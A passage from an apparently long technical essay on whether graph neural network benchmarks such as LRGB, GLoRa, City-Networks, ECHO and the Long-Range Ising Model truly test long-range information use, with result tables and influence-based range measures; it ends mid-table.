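| GINE | 0.1265 → 0.2718 | 0.1339 → 0.2125 | 0.5498 → 0.6621 | 0.3547 → 0.2473 |
| GatedGCN | 0.2873 → 0.3880 | 0.2641 → 0.2922 | 0.6069 → 0.6765 | 0.3357 → 0.2477 |
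| GPS | 0.3748 → 0.4440 | 0.3412 → 0.3884 | 0.6535 → 0.6534 | 0.2500 → 0.2509 |

After tuning, all three message-passing networks beat GPS on both peptide datasets. GCN, the simplest of them, matched the best results then known on Peptides-struct.

Changing the prediction head produced most of the improvement there. Dwivedi and colleagues had used a linear head. When Tönshoff and colleagues replaced it with a two-layer one and changed nothing else, almost the whole gap on Peptides-struct disappeared. The same change accounted for a considerable part of the improvement on Peptides-func. GPS hardly benefited from a deeper head.

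A short calculation shows why the head can matter so much. To make one prediction for a whole molecule, the network has to combine the vectors of all its atoms. Suppose it averages them. With n atoms, final vectors $h_i$ and a linear head with weights $w$, the prediction is

$$\hat y = w^\top\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h_i\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w^\top h_i$$

Each term on the right depends only on the surroundings of one atom. The network can therefore only score each neighbourhood separately and average the scores. A two-layer head computes

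$$\hat y = w^\top\sigma\left(W\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h_i\right)$$

which does not split up in this way. Suppose a peptide kills bacteria only if it contains both fragment P and fragment Q. Under the linear head, a large amount of P can make up for the absence of Q. The two-layer head can respond to the combination, even if the fragments are at opposite ends of the molecule and no message ever passes between them.

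Tönshoff and colleagues explain that transformers depend less on the head because their layers already process information from the whole graph nonlinearly. They point out that a deeper head solves the same problem with much less computation than attention.

However, the tuned GCN was not strictly local. It had six layers and a three-layer head, and on Peptides-struct it used a positional encoding computed from the entire molecule. The experiment that changed only the head is better evidence about distance because it kept the original GCN's five layers and used no positional encoding.

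### The image tasks, where a gap remains

The features in the image datasets have very different scales, and nearly everyone had fed them to the networks unchanged. Tönshoff and colleagues subtracted each feature's mean and divided by its standard deviation, a routine step in computer vision. On PascalVOC-SP, this normalisation accounted for at least half of the improvement for GCN, GINE and GPS. For GatedGCN, normalisation raised the score only slightly but made it vary much less between seeds.

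GPS still leads after these changes. It scores 0.4440 on PascalVOC-SP, against 0.3880 for GatedGCN, and its lead over GatedGCN on COCO-SP grew from 0.077 to 0.096.

The COCO-SP comparison is unusually close to controlled. Both tuned models have eight layers and no positional encoding, and GPS uses GatedGCN for its message passing, so the main difference is attention. Two regions are on average 10.7 hops apart, farther than eight layers of message passing can reach. Attention could plausibly help by letting a model use a distant patch of water to recognise part of a boat. But it could also help because it adds trained weights and nonlinear steps, and gives a different way of choosing among nearby regions.

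*Greener GRASS* (Liao and Póczos, 2024) provides evidence that the form of attention matters a good deal. Its model, GRASS, adds random edges to each graph and applies attention along all the edges. When Liao and Póczos replaced the attention mechanism with other types but kept the added edges and the rest of the model, the score on PascalVOC-SP fell by at least 14.7%.

### A contact metric that did not match its definition

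On PCQM-Contact, the problem was in the evaluation code. For each true contact, the model ranks all the atoms that might be touching a given atom. The score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct partner, averaged over all contacts. Because an atom may touch several others, Dwivedi and colleagues specified a filtered version that removes the other correct partners from the ranking, but their code left them in.

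Suppose an atom has two true contacts, and the model ranks them first and second. The filtered score is 1 for both, but the code gave 1 and 1/2, which lowered the average to 0.75 even though the ranking was correct.

The code also let an atom be its own candidate partner. That answer is never right, but the dot product tends to rank it highly, because a vector is usually similar to itself. Tönshoff and colleagues evaluated the same predictions in all three ways:

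| Tuned model | As the code computed it | Filtered, as defined | Also without self-pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.3424 | 0.3631 | 0.4526 |
| GINE | 0.3509 | 0.3725 | 0.4617 |
| GatedGCN | 0.3495 | 0.3714 | 0.4670 |
| GPS | 0.3498 | 0.3722 | 0.4703 |

GINE ranks highest in the first two columns and GPS in the last, so the choice of filter changes the ranking. It also affects the scores far more than the choice of model does. Anyone comparing PCQM-Contact results has to check which version each score uses.

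### Solved locally, or no better at distance?

Tönshoff and colleagues offer two explanations for why graph transformers do not outperform message-passing networks on the molecular tasks. Models may be able to solve these tasks without long-range information. Alternatively, long-range information may help, but graph transformers may be no better than message-passing networks at using it. Their experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because equal scores are consistent with both.

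*Molecular Fingerprints Are Strong Models for Peptide Function Prediction* (Adamczyk, Ludynia and Czech, 2025) gives good evidence for the first explanation for the peptides. ECFP, an algorithm from chemistry, lists the fragment within two bonds of each atom and counts how often each type of fragment occurs in the molecule. A standard method based on decision trees, rather than a neural network, then makes the prediction from these counts.

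| Method | Peptides-func | Peptides-struct (error) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned GCN | 0.6860 | 0.2460 |
| S²GCN, the best GNN on Peptides-func in their comparison | 0.7311 | 0.2447 |
| Amino acid counts | 0.698 | 0.2665 |
| ECFP, presence of fragments only | 0.7057 | 0.3049 |
| ECFP, presence plus peptide length | 0.6846 | 0.2652 |
| ECFP, fragment counts | 0.7460 | 0.2432 |

The fragment counts beat every GNN in the comparison on both datasets. On Peptides-func, even counts of amino acids and adjacent amino-acid pairs, with no information about atoms, beat the tuned GCN. On Peptides-struct, listing which fragments are present does worse than counting them, but adding the peptide's length closes most of the gap, so much of that task seems to depend on the peptide's size.

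These features are local, but the decision trees can respond to a combination of fragments from opposite ends of a peptide, just as a two-layer prediction head can. The prediction is therefore more than a sum of local scores. However, the method has almost no information about where the fragments are in relation to one another. Its results show that a model can reach the best known scores with almost no such information. The information may still be useful, because an average precision of 0.746 leaves room for improvement.

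Adamczyk and colleagues also shuffled the amino acids in the training peptides. Across the benchmarks they tested, performance fell by no more than about 4%, even with completely random order. This is limited evidence that order doesn't matter in those benchmarks, because fragment counts contain very little information about order in the first place. A more informative test is a task they designed as a counterexample, which is to detect whether a peptide contains a run of charged amino acids, such as three lysines in a row. A language model trained on protein sequences solved it almost perfectly, but the fragment counts did poorly. Since the method does fail when order matters, its success on the peptide datasets suggests that those tasks depend little on order.

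None of this applies to the image tasks, where the gap remained, and nobody seems to have run a similar test on PCQM-Contact.

### How researchers use LRGB now

Many papers still present LRGB scores as evidence of long-range ability. Guerranti, Forte and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Graph Wavelet Networks*, write that the peptide tasks "specifically test long-range propagation". Nagar, Lin and Levie (2026), in *Beyond Oversquashing*, conclude from their LRGB scores that their model learns long-range signals effectively. *Schreier-Coset Graph Rewiring* (2026) treats gains on the peptide tasks as confirmation that its method captures long-range molecular interactions. *Heterophily-Agnostic Hypergraph Neural Networks with Riemannian Local Exchanger* (2026) attributes the lead of graph transformers on the peptide tasks to their global reach, although a tuned GCN had beaten GPS on those tasks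 in 2023.

Other researchers are more careful. In *Graph Hierarchical Recurrence for Long-Range Generalization*, Carotti, Pacini and colleagues (2026) tested their model on established long-range benchmarks but also ran a controlled experiment in which it had to predict distances longer than any in its training data. Bamberger and colleagues argue that the effect of tuning casts doubt on whether the tasks are long-range, but note that LRGB remains the standard way to validate long-range models. Bianchi adds that a model can miss the contribution of distant nodes and still have a low overall error.

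The scores below are among the best reported. The first column gives the best message-passing network from the 2023 reassessment.

| Dataset | Tuned message passing, 2023 | Tuned GPS, 2023 | Among the best reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| PascalVOC-SP | 0.3880 | 0.4440 | 0.5670 (GRASS) |
| COCO-SP | 0.2922 | 0.3884 | 0.4752 (GRASS) |
| Peptides-func | 0.6860 | 0.6534 | 0.7460 (ECFP counts) |
| Peptides-struct (error) | 0.2460 | 0.2509 | 0.2425 (UniGCN) |

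The UniGCN score comes from a comparison by Nagar and colleagues, whose own model reaches 0.7207 on Peptides-func and 0.2439 on Peptides-struct. *Can You Hear Me Now?* (2025), which introduced the ECHO benchmark, describes progress on LRGB as having plateaued. That description fits Peptides-struct, where the best error is only 0.0035 below the tuned GCN's. It fits the image tasks less well, where GRASS beat tuned GPS by a wide margin.

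GRASS has the best image scores in the table, but its 0.6737 on Peptides-func is below the tuned GCN's score. This would be hard to explain if all five tasks measured the same ability, so a single long-range ranking would mean little.

Outdated baselines are another problem. *NearFormer* (Parviz, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) presents a transformer that limits attention to a few nodes with similar features or similar positions in the graph. Its table still gives GCN's untuned scores from 2022, including 0.5930 on Peptides-func and 0.3496 on Peptides-struct. The best NearFormer version for the peptides scores 0.6025 and 0.2527, which is better than the untuned GCN but worse than the tuned one. On PCQM-Contact, NearFormer's best score of 0.3720 is about 0.02 above the tuned networks if both use the original code, but level with them if it is a filtered score.

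Copying tables can introduce errors too. Nagar and colleagues appear to have swapped the labels of the two image datasets. They list GCN at 0.1338 on PascalVOC-SP and 0.2078 on COCO-SP, the reverse of what Tönshoff and colleagues reported. If the labels are switched back, Nagar and colleagues' model scores 0.4259 on PascalVOC-SP and 0.3507 on COCO-SP, below tuned GPS on both.

NearFormer includes one more useful comparison. Parviz and colleagues kept the network and the number of added connections the same and changed only which nodes the connections led to. Connecting each image region to its two most similar regions gave 0.3861 on PascalVOC-SP, while drawing the two from a wider group of about 100 similar regions gave 0.4012. The choice of connections probably caused the gain, but the experiment does not show how many hops those connections spanned.

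### Better data, same inference

LRGB avoids several problems of the citation networks. Its training and test graphs are separate, which rules out label imprinting. The test sets are larger, with 1,429 images for PascalVOC-SP and 26,472 molecules for PCQM-Contact. A common parameter limit makes the models easier to compare. The peptide graphs also have a much larger diameter than Cora, averaging 57 hops compared with Cora's 19, so a model has more opportunity to use distant information if it helps with the task.

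"Long Range Graph Benchmark" (LRGB) repeats the error of inferring what a task needs from the architecture of the models that do well on it. On Cora, a high score for a wide-reaching model could not show that it used distant papers, because a two-layer GCN scored about as well. LRGB included local models that scored worse, but on the peptide datasets this was largely because of their prediction heads or learning rates, so the gap does not by itself show that the tasks need long-range information.

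A performance gap between two models is evidence that long-range information helps only if the models differ solely in how far away that information can come from. On COCO-SP, an evaluator could train GPS twice, once on whole images and once on only the regions within eight hops of the region being labeled. If the restricted version still beat GatedGCN by 0.096, regions more than eight hops away would not explain the lead.

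## Using tasks whose required distance is known

On LRGB, researchers had to infer from models' scores how far information needed to travel. Evaluators can know this distance in advance if they write the labelling rule themselves. Suppose each node's label copies a random bit stored at a node ten hops away, and no nearer node contains that bit. A model that predicts the labels better than chance must then be using information from ten hops away.

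A task needs more than a long-range rule to test whether a network uses distant information. Zhou, Kharlamov and Kostylev (2025), in *GLoRa*, add two conditions. First, every rule that fits the examples, not just the one the designer had in mind, must depend on distant information. Second, the tested architecture must be able to express at least one such rule, because otherwise it is certain to fail. They conclude that every earlier synthetic benchmark they examined breaks one of these conditions.

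### Colour-connectivity: one island or two

Rampášek and Wolf proposed the colour-connectivity task in the same 2021 paper as their sanitised citation splits. They took a fixed graph and coloured half its nodes red, using two random walks from random starting points. The red nodes form either one connected island or two separate ones, and the model has to tell which, with colour as the only feature. The required distance varies with the size and position of the islands.

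The table gives accuracy in per cent with one, two and three layers (or levels, for the hierarchical models). Random guessing would score 50%. Euroroad is a European road network with 1,174 nodes, and the grid has 1,024. Each dataset contains 15,000 colourings of one graph.

| Model | 32×32 grid | Euroroad |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 50.9 / 65.9 / 78.6 | 50.0 / 53.0 / 58.7 |
| GCN with virtual node | 51.2 / 63.0 / 79.8 | 50.2 / 52.8 / 53.0 |
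| GAT | 64.7 / 77.7 / 79.5 | 52.0 / 52.5 / 53.3 |
| ChebNet | 52.9 / 74.4 / 81.4 | 51.3 / 60.1 / 69.5 |
| GIN | 73.9 / 81.3 / 85.3 | 57.1 / 73.4 / 90.3 |
| g-U-Net | 55.0 / 58.5 / 56.5 | 50.0 / 50.0 / 50.0 |
| HGNet (Louvain) | 77.2 / 79.5 / 84.8 | 56.8 / 73.6 / 91.0 |
| HGNet (EdgePool) | 80.3 / 84.2 / 86.4 | 70.5 / 88.4 / 96.0 |

The EdgePool version of HGNet scores highest on both graphs, as expected if using distant information helps on this task. GIN's scores are harder to explain. GIN is an ordinary message-passing network that adds up the vectors of each node's neighbours, and with three layers a node receives information from at most three hops away. It still gets 90.3% on Euroroad, almost 32 points more than a GCN of the same depth. Rampášek and Wolf suspect that GIN learns local rules of thumb that GCN and GAT miss, but they leave the question open.

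Euler's formula for planar graphs suggests what such a rule might look like. On a grid,

$$\text{islands} = \text{red nodes} - \text{red links} + \text{enclosed faces}$$

where a red link joins two red nodes and an enclosed face is a region that red links surround. A solid block of two by three red nodes has 6 nodes, 7 links and 2 faces, which gives one island. A red square and a separate red pair have 6 nodes, 5 links and 1 face, which gives two. In a solid island every face is a single grid square, so the answer follows from counting small patterns and adding up the counts, much as a prediction head can do on LRGB's peptides. Random walks often leave blue holes inside an island, and the count of grid squares then falls short. Local counts are therefore only a clue, and nobody has shown that GIN uses them. But they make it doubtful that a high score on this task requires tracing an island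 from end to end.

Zhou and colleagues agree that the exact rule is long-range, but they object that no GNN they know of can express a rule that fits enough random examples. If they are right, the scores in the table measure how well each model approximates the rule, and GIN learned a good approximation within three hops.

### RingTransfer: fetching one fact

In RingTransfer, the required distance is known exactly. One node in a ring of n nodes carries a code for one of five classes, and the node on the opposite side has to output that class. In a ring of 20 nodes, these two nodes are ten hops apart.

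Zhou and colleagues describe two weaknesses. A given ring has only five different examples, one per class, so a model may memorise them. A model can also ignore the ring, because only one node carries a code and a virtual node can collect it and pass it on, whatever the distance.

When a model uses this shortcut, its results do not show that it can carry information along a path or pick out the right distant node from several candidates.

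### GLoRa: a path without holes

In GLoRa, the label depends on the path between two nodes. Each graph has directed edges, a source node and a target node. The target's label is True if at least one path of up to d steps leads from the source to the target without passing through a "hole", a node marked with a 0.

A single chain with or without a hole would not work as a test, since a model could check for a hole anywhere in the graph. GLoRa therefore adds 5 to 10 side chains, each with its own hole, and scatters a few more holes. True graphs get one extra hole to match the one on the main chain of False graphs. The number of holes then does not predict the label, and the model has to determine whether the holes block every path. The main chain's length also varies, from about two-thirds of d up to d.

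Zhou and colleagues prove that any rule that fits all of a large enough set of these graphs must depend on a path of length d, with a probability as close to 1 as the evaluator likes. The theorem does not give the number of graphs needed. It also covers only perfect fits, so a model with 90% accuracy may be relying on shorter-range information.

The experiment used 10,000 generated graphs for each d from 3 to 15, and every GNN had d + 2 layers, enough to express the intended rule. Accuracy dropped before d = 9 for most systems, and no system did well beyond 11. GatedGCN and its variants stayed accurate at larger d than the others. Graph transformers did badly even at very short lengths.

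Zhou and colleagues then looked for the usual causes of failure in three of the best systems:

- **Over-smoothing.** They compared the final values of the target nodes at d = 6, where accuracy was nearly perfect, and at d = 13, where it was close to chance. At d = 13 the values for True and False graphs overlapped, but they remained widely spread and did not converge.
- **Over-squashing.** The number of side chains is at most ten, whatever d is, so the number of paths into the target does not grow with distance.
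- **Vanishing gradients.** The gradients in the first layers stayed stable and well above zero throughout training.

The argument about over-squashing rules out only crowding that gets worse with distance. It also depends on the edges being directed, because in an undirected graph messages can go back and forth, which greatly increases the number of routes. Models did about equally well on the undirected version, which suggests that the extra routes were not the main problem. The real cause remains unknown. A shortage of examples may contribute, since longer chains can combine in more ways but each training set had 8,000 graphs regardless of d.

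### City-Networks: how far can you get in 16 hops?

GLoRa's graphs are small, averaging 50 nodes at d = 15. Liang and colleagues wanted a known distance on large real networks. Their dataset, City-Networks, which Liang and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, contains the road networks of four cities. Each node is a road junction, and its label comes from

$$\hat\varepsilon_{16}(v) = \max_{u \in N_{16}(v)} \rho_w(v,u)$$

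where $N_{16}(v)$ is the set of junctions within 16 hops of junction v, and $\rho_w(v,u)$ is the length in metres of the shortest road route from v to u. This is the farthest one may have to travel to reach a junction within 16 hops. In a city centre with blocks of 100 metres, it is at most 1.6 km. Around a motorway junction, where the next exit may be kilometres away, it is much larger. Liang and colleagues sort the values into ten equally large groups, and the model predicts the group.

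| | Paris | Shanghai | Los Angeles | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions | 114,000 | 184,000 | 241,000 | 569,000 |
| Road segments | 183,000 | 263,000 | 343,000 | 759,000 |
| Diameter in hops (at least) | 121 | 123 | 171 | 404 |
| Accuracy, features only | 25.5% | 28.4% | 24.1% | 27.9% |
| Accuracy, GCN | 53.2% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 50.1% |
| Accuracy, GraphSAGE | 54.6% | 68.3% | 61.4% | 55.4% |
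| Accuracy, Exphormer | 55.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% | 49.5% |

The diameters are lower bounds because Liang and colleagues measured only the routes between the northernmost and southernmost junctions and between the easternmost and westernmost. GraphSAGE is a message-passing network, and Exphormer is a graph transformer with sparse attention. Neither type of model clearly outperforms the other.

Liang and colleagues rejected plain eccentricity, a node's distance to the farthest node in the whole graph, mainly because a model could predict it from a junction's latitude and longitude without using the graph. Eccentricity is low at central junctions and high at outlying ones. They also could not have adjusted its range, and calculating it exactly on graphs of this size would have taken far too much computation. Raising the 16-hop limit gradually brings back the dependence on location. Labels based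 on 32 hops change more smoothly across the map and follow the coordinates more closely.

In all four cities, every model that fitted in memory was clearly more accurate with 16 layers than with two. Width had a much smaller effect. For Paris, Liang and colleagues also varied how many hops the labels depended on, and trained GCNs with up to 32 layers on each version. Accuracy stopped improving at about 8 layers when the labels depended on 8 hops, and at about 16 layers when they depended on 16. Since the roads and the GCNs were the same and only the labels differed, this is good evidence that extra layers help because they let the model use information from farther away.

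With labels based on 32 hops, however, accuracy also levelled off at about 16 layers. Roads 10 hops away tend to resemble roads 20 hops away, so a model that covers half the route can predict the rest. Therefore, although City-Networks labels use information from up to 16 hops away, a model may reach a given accuracy with a shorter range. The highest achievable accuracy is also unclear. Models get each junction's coordinates and the average length of its roads, but not the length of each road, so even a model with unlimited range might not get a perfect score.

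### ECHO: 17 to 40 hops

*Can You Hear Me Now?* introduced the ECHO benchmark in December 2025. Three of its five tasks use artificial graphs, and each has an exact answer:

- the distance from a marked source node to every other node
- the eccentricity of every node
- the diameter of the graph

The 10,080 graphs include lines, ladders, grids and three kinds of tree, with diameters spread evenly from 17 to 40 hops. Many have narrow passages that all information between two regions must cross. Apart from the mark on the source, each node's only feature is a random number, so a model cannot infer the answer from coordinates.

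The other two tasks use about 170,000 and 196,000 real molecules with the same range of diameters. In one task, the model predicts the electric charge of each atom, and in the other, it predicts the energy of the whole molecule. The labels come from quantum-chemical calculations.

The table shows the average error, measured in hops for the first three tasks. DRew gradually adds links between distant nodes over successive layers, and SWAN's updates keep signals from fading with depth. GHR, a later model from Carotti and colleagues, repeatedly passes messages on the graph and on a coarser copy of it.

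| Model | Distance from source | Eccentricity | Diameter | Charge (×10⁻³) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.10 | 5.23 | 3.83 | 8.42 | 28.1 |
| GIN (GINE for molecules) | 2.23 | 4.87 | 1.63 | 7.18 | 23.6 |
| DRew | 1.28 | 4.65 | 1.24 | 9.09 | 11.3 |
| SWAN | 0.90 | 4.84 | 1.12 | 6.11 | 12.6 |
| GPS | 0.47 | 4.76 | 2.16 | 6.18 | 5.3 |
| GRIT | 0.12 | 5.09 | 1.01 | 7.13 | 25.5 |
| GHR with GINE | 0.04 | 3.46 | 0.75 | 5.40 | 7.2 |

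GRIT, a graph transformer, predicts distances from the source almost perfectly but predicts energy little better than a GCN. As on LRGB, no single ranking of models fits all the tasks. The depth of the prediction head, which had a large effect on LRGB's peptide tasks, made no apparent difference here.

The original models learned little about eccentricity. Their errors range from 4.65 to 5.47 hops, while predicting the same value for every node would give an average error of about 5.5 hops on plain lines with these diameters. GHR did better, and *HOPPER* (Herath, Gopakumar and Sahu, 2026) reports leading results on both eccentricity and distance from the source with a model that learns how to spread information at each hop.

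Training and test graphs have the same range of distances, so a low error doesn't show that a model can handle distances outside that range. Carotti and colleagues retrained several models on source distances of up to 21 hops and tested them on distances of 22 to 40. GPS's error rose from 0.34 to 7.10 hops and GRIT's from 0.46 to 6.80, while GHR's rose only from 0.05 to 0.23. Most of these models had apparently learned to recognise the distances in the training data rather than to measure distance in general.

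For the molecules, "17 to 40 hops" is the size of the graph, not a distance the task is known to require. There are good physical reasons to expect distant atoms to matter, but nearby atoms may determine most of an atom's charge. Each atom's input also includes its distance from the molecule's centre of mass, which already depends on the positions of all the other atoms. Bianchi's experiment with matched surroundings did show that distant atoms affect predicted charges, but "distant" included any atom beyond two to four bonds.

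### The Long-Range Ising Model: a known weight for every distance

Mathys and colleagues published the Long-Range Ising Model benchmark (LRIM) in 2026. Its graphs are square lattices of 256 to 65,536 nodes whose opposite edges join up. Each node has a spin $s_i$ of +1 or −1, and its label is its energy of interaction with all the other spins:

$$y_i = s_i\sum_{j\neq i} \frac{s_j}{r_{ij}^{\,2+\sigma}}$$

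Here $r_{ij}$ is the straight-line distance between the two nodes on the lattice, and σ is 0.6 in the harder version. Every node therefore affects every label by a calculable amount. The score is the base-ten logarithm of the mean squared error, so a score lower by 1 means a tenth of the error.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Spectral Limits of Polynomial Graph Filters on the Long-Range Ising Model Benchmark*, used the formula to calculate what different kinds of predictor could achieve. The table lists some of their reference values beside the scores of trained networks on the harder version with 1,024 nodes. A "filter" here is a weighted sum of the spins around a node, multiplied by the node's own spin.

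| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Zero for every node | +1.29 |
| Best filter within 4 sites | −0.67 |
| Best filter within 8 sites | −1.69 |
| Best polynomial filter of degree 32 | −1.92 |
| GIN | −2.25 |
| Floor for polynomial filters of any degree | −2.68 |
| GatedGCN with virtual node | −3.24 |
| Best filter within 16 sites | −3.66 |
| GatedGCN | −4.09 |
| GPS | −4.13 |
| GHR with GatedGCN | −4.85 |
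| Dilated convolutional network | −4.86 |
| Trained filter covering the whole lattice | −12.29 |

According to the reference values, spins within four sites are enough to remove about 99% of the squared error, so the trained networks differ only in the small error that remains. The logarithm makes those differences visible. This is a fair way to test long-range ability, but a target can depend on every node even if distant nodes matter little.

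The last row shows that the task is easy for a model of the right form. This filter has 1,025 trained parameters and is given no information about how the interaction weakens with distance, yet its error is more than ten million times smaller than that of the best published graph network. Ordinary least squares on the training labels does even better, scoring −28.7. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi conclude that the leaderboard ranks architectures by how closely their form matches the formula. They report that the benchmark's designers foresaw such tailored methods and consider general graph methods the more informative test.

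A polynomial filter, the linear core of GCN-like networks, combines repeated sums over direct neighbours, $p(A)s$, where A is the matrix of links and s the list of spins. Two patterns of spins show why it has an error floor. The first alternates columns of +1 and −1, and the second alternates diagonal stripes two nodes wide. In both, every node has two neighbours with its own spin and two with the opposite spin, so the neighbours sum to zero, and repeating the sum still gives zero. The filter therefore makes the same prediction for both patterns, though the true energy of each node is −1.00 in the first and −0.41 in the second.

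Random spin fields contain some of these patterns, which cause an error that no polynomial can remove. This sets a floor on the score of between −2.5 and −3.5, depending on the lattice size. A degree-32 filter reaches every node of the 1,024-node lattice but scores only −1.92. Two networks adapted from published spectral GNNs, with 32 rounds of propagation, scored −1.92 and −1.98, as the calculation predicted. The problem is that the filter cannot weight different directions and distances separately, but someone who saw only those scores might blame insufficient reach.

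The floor does not apply to networks with nonlinear steps between layers, and several of them score below it, but they have other problems. On the 256-node lattice, GatedGCN scored −2.95 with Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's standard training budget and −3.82 with four times as many steps and a lower learning rate. The dilated convolutional network, which uses the lattice's directions and takes steps of increasing length, did better than this with the standard budget, but Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi could not explain why its score stops where it does.

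A known formula also allows a stronger positive conclusion than LRGB does. On the 1,024-node lattice, GHR takes only 18 steps on the original graph. Carotti and colleagues point out that GHR has a smaller error than the exact formula restricted to the nodes those steps can reach. GHR is therefore very likely getting information from farther away through the coarser copy of the graph.

LRIM's main limitation is that every graph is a lattice. The analysis is limited in the same way because the filters and the floor rely on a lattice's regularity. Graph size also matters, since the best published models trained on 256-node graphs score only about −1.1 on 1,024-node graphs, worse than a filter that uses eight sites.

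### Do added edges make these tasks easy?

A general objection to artificial long-range tasks is that their difficulty comes from the graph rather than the problem. Linking the distant nodes directly would make these tasks short-range, most clearly in the case of RingTransfer.

The objection is weaker for tasks that require more than fetching one fact. On colour-connectivity, adding a virtual node raised a three-layer GCN's accuracy by about a point on the grid but lowered it by more than five points on Euroroad. On LRIM, where lower scores are better, it improved GatedGCN's score from −3.84 to −4.07 on 256 nodes but worsened it from −4.09 to −3.24 on 1,024 nodes. In GLoRa, graph transformers fail even at short lengths, although they can link any two nodes directly, because a link between source and target doesn't show whether the path between them has a hole.

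ECHO's distance task is more vulnerable. GRIT, which uses all-pairs attention, solves it with little error, and supplying shortest-path distances as an extra input would give the model the answer. Evaluators should therefore report any added edges and positional encodings along with the score.

Whether the evaluator should allow added edges also depends on the claim being tested. Added edges change how many steps information has to take, but not which nodes determine the label. Adding edges is therefore legitimate if the claim is that a model uses nodes ten hops away in the original graph, but the evaluator has to forbid it if the claim is that a model can pass information through ten layers without losing it.

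### Known distance against realistic data

The other objection is that artificial tasks do not resemble real data. The ECHO paper itself makes this argument, describing earlier synthetic benchmarks as using small graphs to test narrow problems, far from applications that need deep propagation across large structures.

ECHO shows how hard it is for a benchmark to have both known distances and practical relevance. Its artificial tasks have exact distances, but few people need a neural network to find shortest paths, because standard algorithms already do that perfectly. Chemists care about its molecular tasks, but nobody knows exactly how far the relevant information has to travel in them. City-Networks falls in between because it uses real roads and an artificial label, but the real geography weakened the control over distance.

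A good score on any of these tasks shows at most that an architecture can use distant information when the task requires it. The same architecture, trained on the Cora citation network, may learn to ignore papers more than two citations away and lose little accuracy.

A model's ability to use distant information may not carry over between graphs either. A junction in City-Networks has about three neighbours, and its 16-hop neighbourhood contains about 1,000 junctions, out of at least 114,000 in the network. On Cora, 16 hops reach nearly all of the largest connected component, including one paper with 168 neighbours. A model that retains distant information when each node has only a few neighbours may lose it at a hub in a citation network. Because the graphs differ in this way, a low score on a road network would not rule out success on Cora.

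Assigning artificial labels to the papers in the citation graph itself could narrow this gap. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi mention procedures by Hernandez Caralt and colleagues that turn a given graph into a task with a provable range. On Cora, such a task could show whether a model can use information from six citations away despite the hubs, but not whether predicting the papers' real topics requires that information or whether a model trained on those topics uses it.

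## Measuring how far influence reaches in a trained model

To find out whether a model trained on Cora uses distant papers, an evaluator has to measure the trained model itself. Evaluators usually calculate how much a very small change in one node's features would affect the output at another node.

### Influence and normalised range

The influence of node u on node v is the size of the derivative of v's output with respect to u's features. A node usually has several outputs and many features, so Liang and colleagues add up the absolute values of all the derivatives:

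$$I(v,u) = \sum_i\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial h_{vi}}{\partial x_{uj}}\right|$$

Here $h_{vi}$ is the score of class i at node v, and $x_{uj}$ is feature j of node u. In the chain of three papers used earlier, A's output was about 0.42 times its own feature, plus 0.34 times B's and 0.17 times C's. These three coefficients are the influences on A, and they make up 45%, 37% and 18% of the total.

The normalised range of Bamberger and colleagues is the average distance of the nodes that influence v, weighted by their influence:

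$$\hat\rho_v = \frac{\sum_u I(v,u)\,d(v,u)}{\sum_u I(v,u)}$$

where $d(v,u)$ is the distance between the two nodes. For paper A this gives 0.73 hops.

Suppose that in another model, 0.6 of the influence on a node comes from the node itself, 0.3 from nodes one hop away and 0.1 from nodes five hops away. The range is

$$0.6\times0 + 0.3\times1 + 0.1\times5 = 0.8$$

Although 90% of this model's influence lies within one hop, the remaining 10%, from five hops away, contributes more than half of its range of 0.8. A model that takes 20% of its influence from the node itself and 80% from direct neighbours has the same range. The range alone therefore cannot distinguish the two models, though only the first uses information from five hops away.

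### Why the formula is unique for linear maps

Bamberger and colleagues derive the formula from three requirements for linear maps with one feature and one output per node:

1. The range at v depends only on influences on v.
2. If v's output depends on a single node at distance r, the range is r.
3. If a map consists of two parts that involve different pairs of nodes, its range is the average of the two parts' ranges, weighted by their strengths.

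Any linear map is a sum of pieces that each copy one node's feature to one node's output with some weight. The first requirement discards the pieces that end at other nodes, the second fixes the range of each remaining piece, and the third determines how to combine them, so only one formula satisfies all three.

The result is unique only if one accepts the third requirement, which already asks for an average. An evaluator who wanted the radius that contains 90% of the influence would reject that requirement. An unnormalised version adds up the ranges of the parts, so a Cora paper with 168 neighbours that each have an influence of 1 would have a range of 168, although all its information came from one hop away.

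A GNN is not linear, so its derivatives replace the fixed weights. They give the best linear approximation to the model near one input and can change with the input. Averaging the range over many nodes, and over many graphs if the dataset has them, gives a figure for the dataset.

Predictions for a whole graph, such as a peptide's function, need a different measure. The first derivative gives one number per atom and doesn't show which atoms the model combines. Bamberger and colleagues therefore use the second derivative with respect to the features of two atoms. If a prediction is a sum of separate scores for each atom, these second derivatives are zero for every pair, so the measured range is also zero.

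### Influence hop by hop

A profile of influence by distance is more informative than one average. Liang and colleagues compute the total influence of all nodes exactly h hops from v,

$$T_h(v) = \sum_{u:\,d(v,u)=h} I(v,u)$$

and average it over all nodes v. Their own measure of range is the average of h weighted by $T_h(v)$, which Bamberger and colleagues describe as a special case of theirs.

They use the total influence at each distance because an average would dilute the influence of rare but important nodes. On a road grid, the number of junctions exactly h hops away grows roughly in proportion to h. If only one of them matters, the average influence at that distance shrinks as 1/h, while the total stays the same.

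The total has the opposite weakness, since many negligible influences can add up to a large one. If a graph transformer gave equal weight to every node, its profile would only reflect the number of nodes at each distance, and its range would equal the average distance between nodes.

Computing the derivatives is practical on sparse graphs. On the road networks, Liang and colleagues sampled 10,000 junctions, and the calculation took less than 30 minutes on one graphics card. It is much harder on ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,000 papers that is only 25 hops across, because a paper has many others within a few hops. The calculation for the graph transformer GPS ran out of memory on this network.

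### Cora against the road networks

Liang and colleagues measured the range of 16-layer models on City-Networks, whose labels depend on junctions up to 16 hops away, and on several older datasets. In the table, SGFormer is another graph transformer, and the last column gives the lowest and highest values across the cities.

| Model | Cora | Amazon-Ratings | PascalVOC-SP | Road networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
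| GCN | 2.56 | 1.92 | 3.38 | 4.86–6.09 |
| GraphSAGE | 2.37 | 1.80 | 2.99 | 4.92–5.97 |
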